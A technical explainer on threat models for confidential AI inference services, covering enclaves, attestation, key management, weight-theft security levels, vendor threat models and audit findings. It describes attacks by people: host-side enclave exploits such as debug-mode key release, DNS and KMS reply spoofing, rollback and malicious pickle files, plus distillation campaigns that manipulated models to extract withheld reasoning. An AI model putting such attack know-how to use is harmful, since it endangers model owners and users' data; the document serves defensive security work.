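# Threat Model for a Confidential AI Inference Service: Enclave Builds, Model Provisioning and Trust in the Provider

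## The parties, the protected computation and the parts of the service

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that the operator of the computer can read neither the model nor the data the model processes. Inference is the use of a trained model to turn an input, such as a user's prompt, into an output. The model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order and layout of the calculations, and weights, which are the numbers that training produces and the calculations use. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published by Pattern Labs and Anthropic in June 2025, presents a reference design for such a service. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.

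### Why encrypted disks and network links leave the model exposed

A provider can keep weights encrypted on disk, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections, encrypts a prompt on its way to the server. But to produce an output, the processor multiplies input values by weights, and it needs the unencrypted numbers to do so. The decrypted weights, the prompt and the answer are therefore all in the machine's memory while the model runs. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An administrator of either, or an intruder who has taken over either, can copy the whole model without breaking any encryption.

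Fully homomorphic encryption would let the server process a prompt without seeing its plaintext. The client encrypts the prompt, the server calculates directly on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mentioned the technique only in a footnote in 2025, judging it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires.

Encrypted inference has become much faster since. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, passed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) through Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). An older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. With a different implementation, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, processed a prompt of that length in 94.5 seconds on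 one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. An unencrypted pass takes well under a second. Generating the answer is slower still. *Cachemir* (2026) reports a best figure of 1.61 minutes per token for the same model, so a reply of 250 tokens, fewer than 200 words, would take nearly seven hours. Llama-3-8B is also a small model; the largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

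The overhead comes from the arithmetic. CKKS, the encryption scheme used by both Fan and You, supports addition, multiplication and the rotation of packed lists of numbers. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which programmers must replace with polynomial approximations. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support, and a slow operation called bootstrapping has to restore that capacity.

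Even if these systems were fast, they would protect the prompts but not the model weights. Fan and colleagues leave the weights in plaintext on the server and exclude their protection from the system's goals, so the operator can still copy them. Secure multi-party computation, which splits a calculation among several computers so that none sees all of it, can protect both. However, it requires constant communication between those computers during inference and often assumes that their owners do not collude. For large models, the remaining option is hardware that decrypts the data only where the operator cannot read it.

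### Three parties and two aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference service. The model owner is usually whoever trained the model, but can also be a company that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own data. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider runs the machines. It may rent out infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service, or sell a ready-made inference service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI.

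The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two parties, and the data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The provider has no secret of its own in this scheme, but it wants to assure its customers that it cannot read theirs.

These wishes lead to two aims that need separate designs. The confidential data aim is to give the data owner something like an end-to-end encrypted channel to the model itself. The protection must also cover stored data, such as cached prompts and documents the model retrieves while answering. Ideally, the data owner can also check which software is handling the data and audit what that software does with it. Without such a check, the data may still be safe, but the data owner has to take the model owner's word for it.

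Under the confidential model aim, only software that the model owner has approved may access the weights and architecture. The owner can then place a model in a cloud, at the edge of a telephone network or on a customer's premises without giving anyone there a usable copy. The aim also includes defending against attempts to reconstruct the model from its behaviour in service.

A service can pursue either aim alone. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines needs to protect patient records but has no secret weights. A provider can also protect only the weights, by decrypting prompts at its own front end and passing them in the clear to the software that guards the model. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a short companion to the reference design, user text has to appear in the clear on both the server that turns a prompt into tokens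 and the server that runs the model. The weights appear in the clear only on the second server, which makes them the simpler case.

### What happens when an enclave starts

Both aims depend on the trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the processor isolates a program's memory from the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's operator. The program inside is called the enclave. It may be a single process or a complete virtual machine. The second kind is called a confidential virtual machine, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both support it. The host is the machine and system software around the enclave. A TEE also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features, which would otherwise let the host watch or alter the program as it runs.

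Isolation alone does little for a model owner in another city, who cannot see what software the provider has actually started. Attestation supplies the missing proof. Reduced to its simplest form, a launch goes like this:

1. The host loads the enclave's software into isolated memory.
2. The platform computes a cryptographic hash of that software, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes a single bit. This hash is the measurement.
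3. The hardware signs a statement of the measurement and of the enclave's configuration, including whether debugging is off. The signed statement is the attestation evidence. Its authority comes from the root of trust: a key held in the hardware, and the certificates above it that vouch for that key.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, that is, a measurement it has been told to accept.
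5. If both checks succeed, a key management service (KMS) releases a secret to the enclave, typically a decryption key. A KMS holds keys and performs operations with them under a policy, and here the policy names the enclave that may benefit.

The host loads the enclave's software, so a dishonest host can load any software it likes. It gains little by doing so, because altered software produces a different measurement, the comparison fails, and the key is not released. The enclave holds nothing worth stealing until it receives the key in the last step.

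The root of trust can be outside the main processor. Anthropic's own sketch uses a trusted platform module, a common security chip, to measure each stage of the boot process. A key server then checks the resulting proof and decides whether to trust the machine.

Attestation cannot show that a program is free of flaws. An enclave with a bug that leaks weights still has a valid measurement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input, which does not cover whether the program is any good. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) accordingly rates confidential computing, meaning work inside attested TEEs, as a "useful, but partial" defence against a privileged operator. It adds that even the stronger evidence comes largely from model inference and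 only partly applies to AI agents that keep memories and operate tools.

### The three components and the path of a model

The reference design has three components. An enclave build environment turns source code into the image that the host will load. A model provisioning procedure encrypts the model. The inference service runs on the provider's machine and consists of the enclave and helper programs outside it.

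Before any model is involved, engineers compile and package the enclave program and record its measurement, which goes into the KMS policy as a reference value. The program is a generic loader and invoker that decrypts, loads and runs whatever model it receives. Because it isn't specific to any model, one enclave program can serve many models and seldom needs to change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic insist that the image contain no secrets belonging to the model owner, because anyone who obtains the image can reverse-engineer it. They also want the source code open to audit by the parties whose data the program will handle.

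To provision the finished model, the owner first encrypts its weights and architecture with a data key. Commonly, a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key and stays in the KMS. The encrypted model can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the enclave requires, because it is useless without the data key.

On the provider's host machine, a helper program starts the enclave and sends it the encrypted model through a channel that is the enclave's only link to the outside. The enclave presents its attestation evidence, obtains the data key, decrypts the model and begins to answer prompts. All its traffic with the KMS, the storage and the users passes through the host, so the enclave has to encrypt anything that needs protection.

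Anthropic has been exploring a version with a smaller trusted part. Most of its inference server stays outside that part, where engineers can change it often without affecting security. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and looks to the rest of the system like an accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic. The loader accepts only programs that a secured build server has signed, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic described this as early research and did not promise a product.

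These measures do not protect a model before provisioning. If the model was trained outside a TEE, a plaintext copy existed, and an insecure backup of that copy would leave the model exposed despite them.

### Why developers worry about stolen weights

Developers have a commercial reason to want this protection, and increasingly a national-security one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the case. Weights are the product of a training run's computing power, data and algorithmic work. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief gets the result without paying for it. To run the stolen model, the thief needs hardware, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the architecture, which the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor or restrict what the stolen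 copy does.

Weights are also easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to research know-how, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. An enclave is of limited use for protecting that know-how. The new report is a companion to the 2024 one, whose levels for weights still apply.

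Those levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each describes the attacker that a system should withstand. SL4 means that a system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, a group that takes in many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking teams. SL5 means that it could plausibly thwart most of their top-priority operations, the handful to which the most capable states give precedence. At SL4 RAND calls for confidential computing "when available", and attaches three conditions:

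- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never be stored anywhere else.
- The TEE must run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

These conditions are hard to meet. RAND noted that the GPU implementations of 2024 failed the physical-attack condition, and because the key must never leave the TEE, an outside KMS cannot hold it, although that would be convenient. A TEE is also not enough by itself. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security and hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system, and SL5 requires eight layers. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would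 seriously hinder the most capable ones. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though not yet ready for production.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for a security level they hope AI companies can reach by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Accelerators would need their own root of trust, memory isolation that the host cannot override, encrypted links to one another and protection against tampering. Current hardware still falls short of these requirements. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft also keeps the most sensitive models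 on a network with no outside connection, for research and internal use. A public internet service does not fit that design, so SL4 is the more relevant level for confidential inference. Most developers may not have reached SL4 yet. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to rank such measures against the field's other options. More than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society contributed, 14 of them in a workshop to score the candidates. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, the sharing of incident reports and permission rules for AI agents. A related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, came eighth. Neither made the top ten for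 cost-effectiveness, a score that discounts importance by the effort required and by how much others are already doing.

The ranking provides less independent support than it seems to, because a small group of people set the security levels, drew up the design meant to help meet them and helped to organise the vote on its importance. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, is an author of both this agenda and RAND's 2024 report, and Sella Nevo of RAND also worked on both. The paper discloses that Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The company also co-wrote the reference design. But other developers have reached similar conclusions. Gekker and colleagues point out that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models.

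The obstacles that the agenda lists help explain the low ranking on cost-effectiveness. The industry has no common standard for checking attestation evidence from different makers' TEEs. Managing keys at scale is complicated, and a company whose service fails or comes under attack has to investigate without looking inside the enclave. Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as "substantial", even though Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential inference on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic on AWS.

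## What the attacker controls and what counts as a breach

In the threat model that Pattern Labs and Anthropic use for confidential inference, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including every network link, every storage bucket that holds encrypted weights, and every machine in the service, even those that run enclaves. An intruder or a dishonest employee might gain this control gradually, while the service provider has most of it from the start. Each of the three parties also treats the other two as attackers, so the design fails if one party can read another's secrets, even if the party that can read them is honest.

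Suppose a model has one trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total. Its owner runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider, and a hospital sends it patient records to summarise. On the assumptions above, the attacker already has the encrypted 2 TB file, which takes less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit link. The attacker lacks only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes (256 bits). The limits RAND wants on how fast data can leave the system could slow the theft of 2 TB of decrypted weights but would hardly slow the theft of a 32-byte key.

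### Reading, altering and switching off

In the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers define a TEE by three properties. Each corresponds to a kind of breach:

- **Data confidentiality:** outsiders cannot view data in use. The cloud provider would breach it by reading the weights or a patient's record.
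- **Data integrity:** outsiders cannot add, remove or alter data in use. Changing a drug dose in a prompt would breach it, and so would changing the weights.
- **Code integrity:** outsiders cannot add, remove or alter running code. An attacker would breach it by making the enclave program copy its memory to a log.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model covers code integrity and data confidentiality but omits data integrity, although elsewhere they require that nobody manipulate the data owner's data. The omission matters because, according to the Consortium, chips differ most in how they handle integrity, rollback and replay attacks. In a rollback or replay attack, the attacker replaces the current value with an older, genuine one. Encryption alone does not reveal the replacement, because the old value still decrypts correctly.

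Some harmful acts do not count as breaches. A cloud provider can switch the machines off, but the Consortium excludes such denial of service because current TEEs do not prevent it. Stealing the encrypted model file is not a breach either, because it does not expose the model, though the thief can keep the file in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

### Uneconomic is weaker than impossible

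The Consortium aims to restrict a platform's owner or operator enough that exploiting their position is "not an economically or logically viable attack". It concedes that "absolute security" does not exist and that states and some academic institutions weigh costs differently from other attackers.

A good cipher offers stronger protection than a TEE, because nobody knows a way to find a random 256-bit key by trial and error, whatever the budget. Attacks on a TEE may well exist, and its designers try to make them cost more than they are worth. Roughly, an attack pays when the value of the secret multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. If the model in the example were worth the nearly $200 million that training Gemini Ultra reportedly cost, a one-in-ten chance of stealing it would justify spending up to about $20 million. Protection that costs $1 million to defeat might therefore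 be ample for a morning's patient records but far too weak for the model's weights.

Weights are also harder to protect because every machine that serves the model holds the same ones. An attacker can choose the weakest machine and needs to succeed only once, whereas someone stealing prompts gets only those the compromised machine handles while the access lasts. The Consortium's goal covers only the cost of attacking the enclave, and an attacker who finds that too expensive may instead bribe someone with access to the keys.

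The Consortium includes attacks through software, communication protocols and cryptography in its scope. It also includes basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between components or extracting data from chilled memory chips, and crude supply-chain tampering, such as adding a debugging port. It excludes long or invasive physical attacks, such as those using electron microscopes, and sabotage during chip manufacture or when the maker installs a chip's keys.

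### Five positions from which to attack

The table applies these assumptions to the example. Its last column lists the main obstacle that an attacker in each position faces.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker could steal | What the attacker could alter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator at the cloud provider | The encrypted model and the timing and size of requests; weights and prompts only through a further flaw | Which program starts, network traffic, and whether the service runs at all | Isolation, attestation and encrypted connections |
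| Build engineer | Weights and prompts, through a leak hidden in the enclave program | Anything the enclave calculates, including the hospital's summaries | Code review and independent rebuilding |
| KMS administrator | The data key and, with the encrypted file, the whole model | The key-release policy; also the model, by encrypting a changed version under the same key | Limits on who can edit the policy, and logs of every decryption |
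| Chip vendor, or an intruder there | Weights and prompts, through forged attestation evidence or a planted flaw | The hardware and firmware that enforce isolation | The vendor's own security |
| Technician with rack access | Weights, prompts or keys, read from memory or its connections | Memory contents, or components swapped before installation | Memory encryption and physical security |

The host administrator has the broadest access but needs a further flaw to reach the secrets. A build engineer needs no such flaw, because they can hide a leak in the program before colleagues record its measurement. That measurement then becomes the reference value, and attestation correctly confirms that the leaking program is running. The KMS administrator can decrypt the file on another machine without using the enclave. If the model owner keeps the key and the encrypted file in the same cloud account,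 one stolen administrator password may be enough to obtain both.

The three parties can hold these attacker positions themselves. If the model owner employs the build engineer, the hospital has to treat that engineer as a possible attacker on its records. If the cloud provider owns the KMS, the model owner has to consider the provider's staff as possible attackers in two rows of the table. The hospital can also attack the model by sending malformed input that exploits a bug in the enclave program.

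### Who has to act on which risk

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced. Systemic risks come from the hardware, vendors or cryptography the service relies on, such as a flaw in the processor or accelerator, malicious code planted at a supplier, a broken cipher or a stolen attestation key. Introduced risks come from how this service was built, such as a bug in the enclave program, an enclave that can start in debug mode, an overly permissive KMS policy or an insecure build machine.

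The people who build the service can prevent introduced risks by designing it carefully, adding several layers of defence, and commissioning security reviews and simulated attacks. For systemic risks, they mostly depend on others, so they should watch for published vulnerabilities and install patches quickly. For models that need SL5, RAND also recommends having a team of experts look for undiscovered flaws in the components that protect the weights.

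Patching is harder when the attacker controls the host. In the example, the cloud provider installs firmware updates, and a hostile provider could keep the vulnerable version. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes a remedy called TCB recovery. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything the protection depends on. After a repair, new attestation evidence that the flawed version could not have forged shows that the update was installed. This helps only if the verifier stops accepting evidence from machines without the update. The chip vendor has to write the fix, the provider has to install it, and the model owner and the hospital have to insist on it. If they keep accepting the old version, they add an introduced risk to the systemic one.

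One of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's own examples blurs the distinction. They describe a KMS that checks attestation signatures incorrectly and so accepts a malicious enclave as the approved one, and they class this as a systemic, cryptographic risk. But they also discuss a KMS that the model owner builds, and warn that checking attestation evidence correctly is one of the hard parts of building it. If the owner's engineers wrote the faulty check, no vendor will issue a patch, and the owner has to find the mistake. The same bug would be systemic in a KMS supplied by the cloud provider. The classification depends on who maintains the component, so a service needs a named maintainer for each component before the two categories are of much use.

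Side channels do not fit neatly into either category. A side channel reveals a secret through an indirect effect, such as the time or power a calculation uses. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that processes a secret number bit by bit. It performs a doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. The addition takes extra time and power, so an observer who measures either can work out the bits. The hardware makes the difference visible, but the programmer can remove it by inserting a dummy addition for every 0. The Consortium therefore makes prevention a shared duty of TEE vendors, other suppliers and application developers. A model owner that treats side channels as purely systemic and waits for a patch may leave its own code exposed.

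### Nvidia's division of roles

Nvidia published a reference architecture in 2026 for companies that want to run someone else's proprietary model on infrastructure they control. It has two versions, one for confidential virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of machines. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* replaces the three parties of the reference design with seven roles. The table summarizes the version for virtual machines.

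| Role | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved program and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
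| Confidential-computing software provider | Correct implementation, measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Application behaviour, user permissions and logging | Model keys or unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the policy correctly and keeping audit records | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
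| End user | Supplying permitted inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

The longer list includes jobs that the three-party scheme does not list separately, such as the key-release authority, which decides what programs get the model key. According to Nvidia's *Primary Roles*, the model provider runs that service or contracts someone else to run it. The hospital in the example would therefore have no direct say over which programs get the key.

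Nvidia also lists what its architecture does not protect against:

- a malicious guest image, meaning the software that the model provider supplies for the confidential virtual machine
- vulnerable inference code inside that machine
- an application that logs the prompts it handles
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels
- physical attack
- denial of service

For the hospital, the malicious guest image is the most serious exclusion. The reference design addresses this with source code that every party can audit, but Nvidia considers it unnecessary for the parties to have unrestricted review of each other's proprietary code. The parties instead agree on signed software, measurements, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy. A short list of permitted connections limits where a malicious program could send patient records, but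 none of these arrangements shows the hospital what the program does with a record before sending its answer. Nvidia accepts that high-assurance deployments may still need source review, outside audits or reproducible builds, especially if the code handles regulated data. Patient records are regulated in most countries, so a hospital would probably need such checks.

The exclusion of physical attack matters more to the model owner. The Consortium includes basic physical attacks in its scope, RAND requires protection against physical attacks at SL4, and Nvidia promises no such protection. The Consortium's definition of confidential computing therefore covers the technician in the table of attackers, but Nvidia's architecture, which is sold under the same name, does not. A model owner who places weights on a customer's premises has to settle in advance whether physical attacks are covered,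 because the customer employs the technician.

### Cohere's promise to the data owner

Cohere, a language model developer, offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. The goal of its *Security Model* is to prevent the infrastructure provider, the operators of the serving software, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading the hospital's prompts and responses during inference. The goal does not include keeping the model weights secret.

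The customer's software checks the attestation result before sending any data. It then encrypts each request with keys that are generated inside the TEE and that Cohere never receives, so load balancers and other machines along the way carry only ciphertext. Nvidia's threat model excludes a malicious image. Cohere addresses this threat by making the software images open source and the build reproducible, so that outsiders can compare the running program with its published code, though this works only if some of them make the comparison.

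Cohere's customers still have to trust the processor, the GPU, the firmware on both, Intel's attestation service, the build pipeline and their own computers. Cohere lists the cloud provider among the parties they need not trust, but acknowledges that some low-level components from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform are closed source. Attestation can show that these components are genuine and which versions are running, but customers cannot inspect their code as they can Cohere's. Customers therefore still have to trust the cloud provider to some extent, and how much varies by platform.

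Like Nvidia, Cohere leaves side channels and availability unsolved. It also leaves metadata exposed, so an observer can still see when the hospital sends requests, how large they are and which model it uses. Cohere describes the unsolved physical attacks more narrowly than Nvidia does, listing those that need deep access to the hardware, such as measuring power use or probing a chip. Its lists do not make clear whether this category includes attacks using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory, which require access to the rack but not opening the chip.

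These differences make "confidential computing" a poor description of what a buyer gets. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group, now warns against reading too much into the term. Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a set of capabilities that a company can adopt on a server, across a network or within the program itself, with benefits that increase as integration deepens. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concluded in a position paper that the technology cannot secure an entire system by itself. It advised users to include the residual risks in their threat models and to adopt the technology only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development.

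### Copying a model through its answers

Even a flawless enclave has to return answers, and a competitor can use them to train its own model. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models, but it also works on someone else's. The competitor gets a model with some of the original's abilities without needing the 2 TB file or its key.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation of this kind that began in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer. They did this without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

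In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

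Limits on outgoing data are of little use here. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens of about 4 bytes each, the total would have been 64 gigabytes, roughly 3% of the size of the example model. That is ordinary traffic for a popular service when spread over thousands of accounts and several months. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require defences against reconstructing a deployed model, but their catalogue of systemic and introduced risks does not list reconstruction.

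Developers instead use defences that work on accounts and responses. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) combines changes to model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, a reduction in harvested data of around 90 to 99 percent. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted. That is substantial progress, but the figure can include only the distillers that Anthropic has detected.

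Detecting distillation can conflict with the hospital's wish for privacy. Anthropic observed that one distillation prompt may look harmless, and that the pattern appears only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If customers encrypt their prompts all the way into the enclave, the model owner cannot compare prompts across accounts outside it. The owner could put a classifier inside, but it would miss the pattern if it processed each prompt separately, and to compare prompts from many customers it would have to store the data that the hospital does not want the service to keep. The owner would still have account details, payment records and the timing and volume of requests. Anthropic used such evidence to trace the three campaigns, and Cohere lists some of the same metadata as a residual risk to its customers' privacy.

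## Attacks from the host through the enclave's own interfaces

Even if the processor isolates memory exactly as its maker promises, the host still starts the enclave, supplies its settings and carries its traffic. A hostile host can abuse each of these jobs without attacking the hardware.

Much of the detailed evidence concerns Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A Nitro enclave is a stripped-down virtual machine that takes its memory and processor cores from a rented server, the parent instance. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, it can communicate only through a local socket to the parent. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from Trail of Bits, a security company that audits such systems, assumes that the attacker controls the parent's operating system but that Amazon's hypervisor behaves correctly. With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the attacker controls the hypervisor too and can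 interfere with more of what the enclave receives.

### Starting the wrong program

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for an authenticated launch, which uses attestation to check that the enclave is the approved one. Without this check, the host can substitute a program that copies whatever it receives. The substitute gets the weights only if the KMS skips the check. Prompts are more exposed, because the substitute can copy a patient record if the hospital's software sends it without checking the enclave.

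In the reference design, programs that the service provider runs outside the enclave perform the launch check. The threat model puts those programs under the attacker's control, so their check can catch a botched update but not a hostile provider. The parties that hold the secrets therefore have to do the check themselves, the KMS before it releases the data key and the hospital's software before it sends a record. Both also have to confirm that the evidence was not relayed from another machine.

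The check's reliability depends on how the enclave image is measured. The first part of Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) examines Amazon's method. The main measurement hashes the image's sections end to end without marking the boundaries between them, so bytes can move between neighbouring sections without changing the hash. Trail of Bits considered this unexploitable at the time but advised checking two narrower measurements as well. Amazon's public tool for describing an image also reads the file differently from the hypervisor, so an owner who uses the tool on someone else's image may record a reference value that differs from the measurement of the program that runs.

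Meta's AI service for WhatsApp had more serious gaps. It runs features such as message summaries in confidential virtual machines, so that Meta itself cannot read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit before launch that found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Two allowed an attacker to take over the enclave while its attestation evidence remained valid:

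- **Environment variables** are short text settings that a program reads when it starts. The system loaded them after the hardware had taken the measurement. A Meta insider could have added a setting that loaded malicious code, which could then have logged every message.
- **ACPI tables** describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The measurement omitted them, so a hostile hypervisor could have invented devices with access to protected memory and used them to extract messages or keys.

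Meta now restricts the characters allowed in environment variables and rejects dangerous variables. A custom bootloader verifies the ACPI tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the TEE, and expects other deployments to repeat such mistakes. In a service with secret weights, either flaw would have exposed the weights as well as the prompts.

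### Debug mode

Developers need to see inside an enclave while building it, so TEEs have a debug mode that lifts some of the isolation. According to AWS, a Nitro enclave launched in debug mode, or with a console attached, produces attestation evidence whose measurements are all zeros. That evidence therefore does not match a KMS policy that names the approved measurement, and the request is denied.

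The danger is that an engineer loosens the policy for testing and never tightens it again. All debug enclaves report the same zeros, whatever program they contain, so a policy that accepts zeros would release the data key to any program the host chose to run. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug enclave can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well. Engineers can avoid this by debugging with a public model and a test key that decrypts nothing else.

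Other TEEs report debugging as a separate setting in the evidence, so a verifier that compares only measurements can miss it. Trail of Bits' full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), describes a similar problem in WhatsApp's client, which did not enforce all the protections available in AMD's guest policy, a group of launch settings.

### Hostile files and requests

An approved enclave with debugging off still has to interpret data from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that parses model files or user data could let an attacker run code in the enclave or extract its memory. Attestation would not reveal the takeover, and Linux's internal access controls would not help much. Trail of Bits advises assuming that if any component is compromised, the whole enclave is. A bug in the code that handles prompts could therefore expose the weights to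 an ordinary customer.

The WhatsApp audit found that the servers stored and loaded models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so loading a doctored file can run an attacker's code. Authenticated encryption, which reveals any change to the file, stops a host that lacks the data key but not someone who has it, such as a malicious KMS administrator. A format that contains only numbers and their layout prevents both from running code this way, although the code that reads it can still have bugs. Trail of Bits believes that negative testing, in which engineers supply malicious input or make components misbehave, would have caught many of the problems the audit found.

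An enclave that parses its inputs correctly can still leak information. The parent instance can time a Nitro enclave's replies almost as precisely as the system clock allows, which makes timing side channels a particular concern. Detailed error messages can also help an attacker work out the enclave's state, and Trail of Bits recommends keeping them generic.

### False replies from DNS and the KMS

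The enclave has to reach the KMS through the host to obtain the data key. It may first use DNS to look up the server's address. Plain DNS does not authenticate its answers, so the host can reply with the address of a machine it controls. TLS should expose this, because that machine has no valid certificate for the KMS. But if the enclave's TLS client does not check certificates, the host can impersonate the KMS and read or alter the exchange.

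The third part of Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) recommends that the enclave itself start the TLS connection and accept only certificates issued by Amazon's authority, whose certificate is part of the measured image. A false DNS answer then only makes the connection fail. Parsing bugs remain a risk, because the client has to read DNS replies and the start of the TLS exchange before it can verify who sent them.

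Certificate checks also depend on the date. An attacker who sets the enclave's clock back can make it accept an expired certificate. A Nitro enclave can take the time from Amazon's hypervisor, which is trusted in the enclave's threat model. A confidential virtual machine needs another source of time, because its hypervisor may be hostile.

Amazon's KMS also encrypts the secret part of its reply to a public key that the enclave includes in its attestation evidence, so only the enclave can read it. This doesn't prove that the reply came from the KMS, because anyone can encrypt something with a public key. Without TLS, the host can replace the reply with a data key of its own choosing, encrypted in the same way. The host can then read any cached prompts that the enclave encrypts with that key, or supply a different model if the enclave uses the key to decrypt one.

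The host can also mount a rollback attack by swapping stored files, without altering any traffic. Suppose the model owner encrypted two versions of a model under one wrapping key, then withdrew the older version because it gave dangerous medical advice. The host can give the enclave the old file and its encrypted data key. The KMS then decrypts the data key, and the enclave serves the withdrawn model to the hospital.

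An encryption context, a label that must be the same at encryption and decryption, prevents this swap if the enclave knows which label to expect. If the host supplies the label, it can swap that too. The reference design's generic loader is built to run any model and so has no built-in label, which means the model owner has to send it over an authenticated channel. A host that can choose the wrapping key may also direct the enclave to an unprotected one, so Trail of Bits recommends writing the key's full identifier into the measured image.

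Trail of Bits has disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use the LUKS2 disk-encryption format. An attacker with access to the disks could use them to extract confidential data and change what was stored.

### Broad allow-lists and unneeded software

A Nitro enclave reaches outside services through a proxy on the parent instance, and a configuration file lists the services the enclave may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too broad or fall out of date as the enclave program changes.

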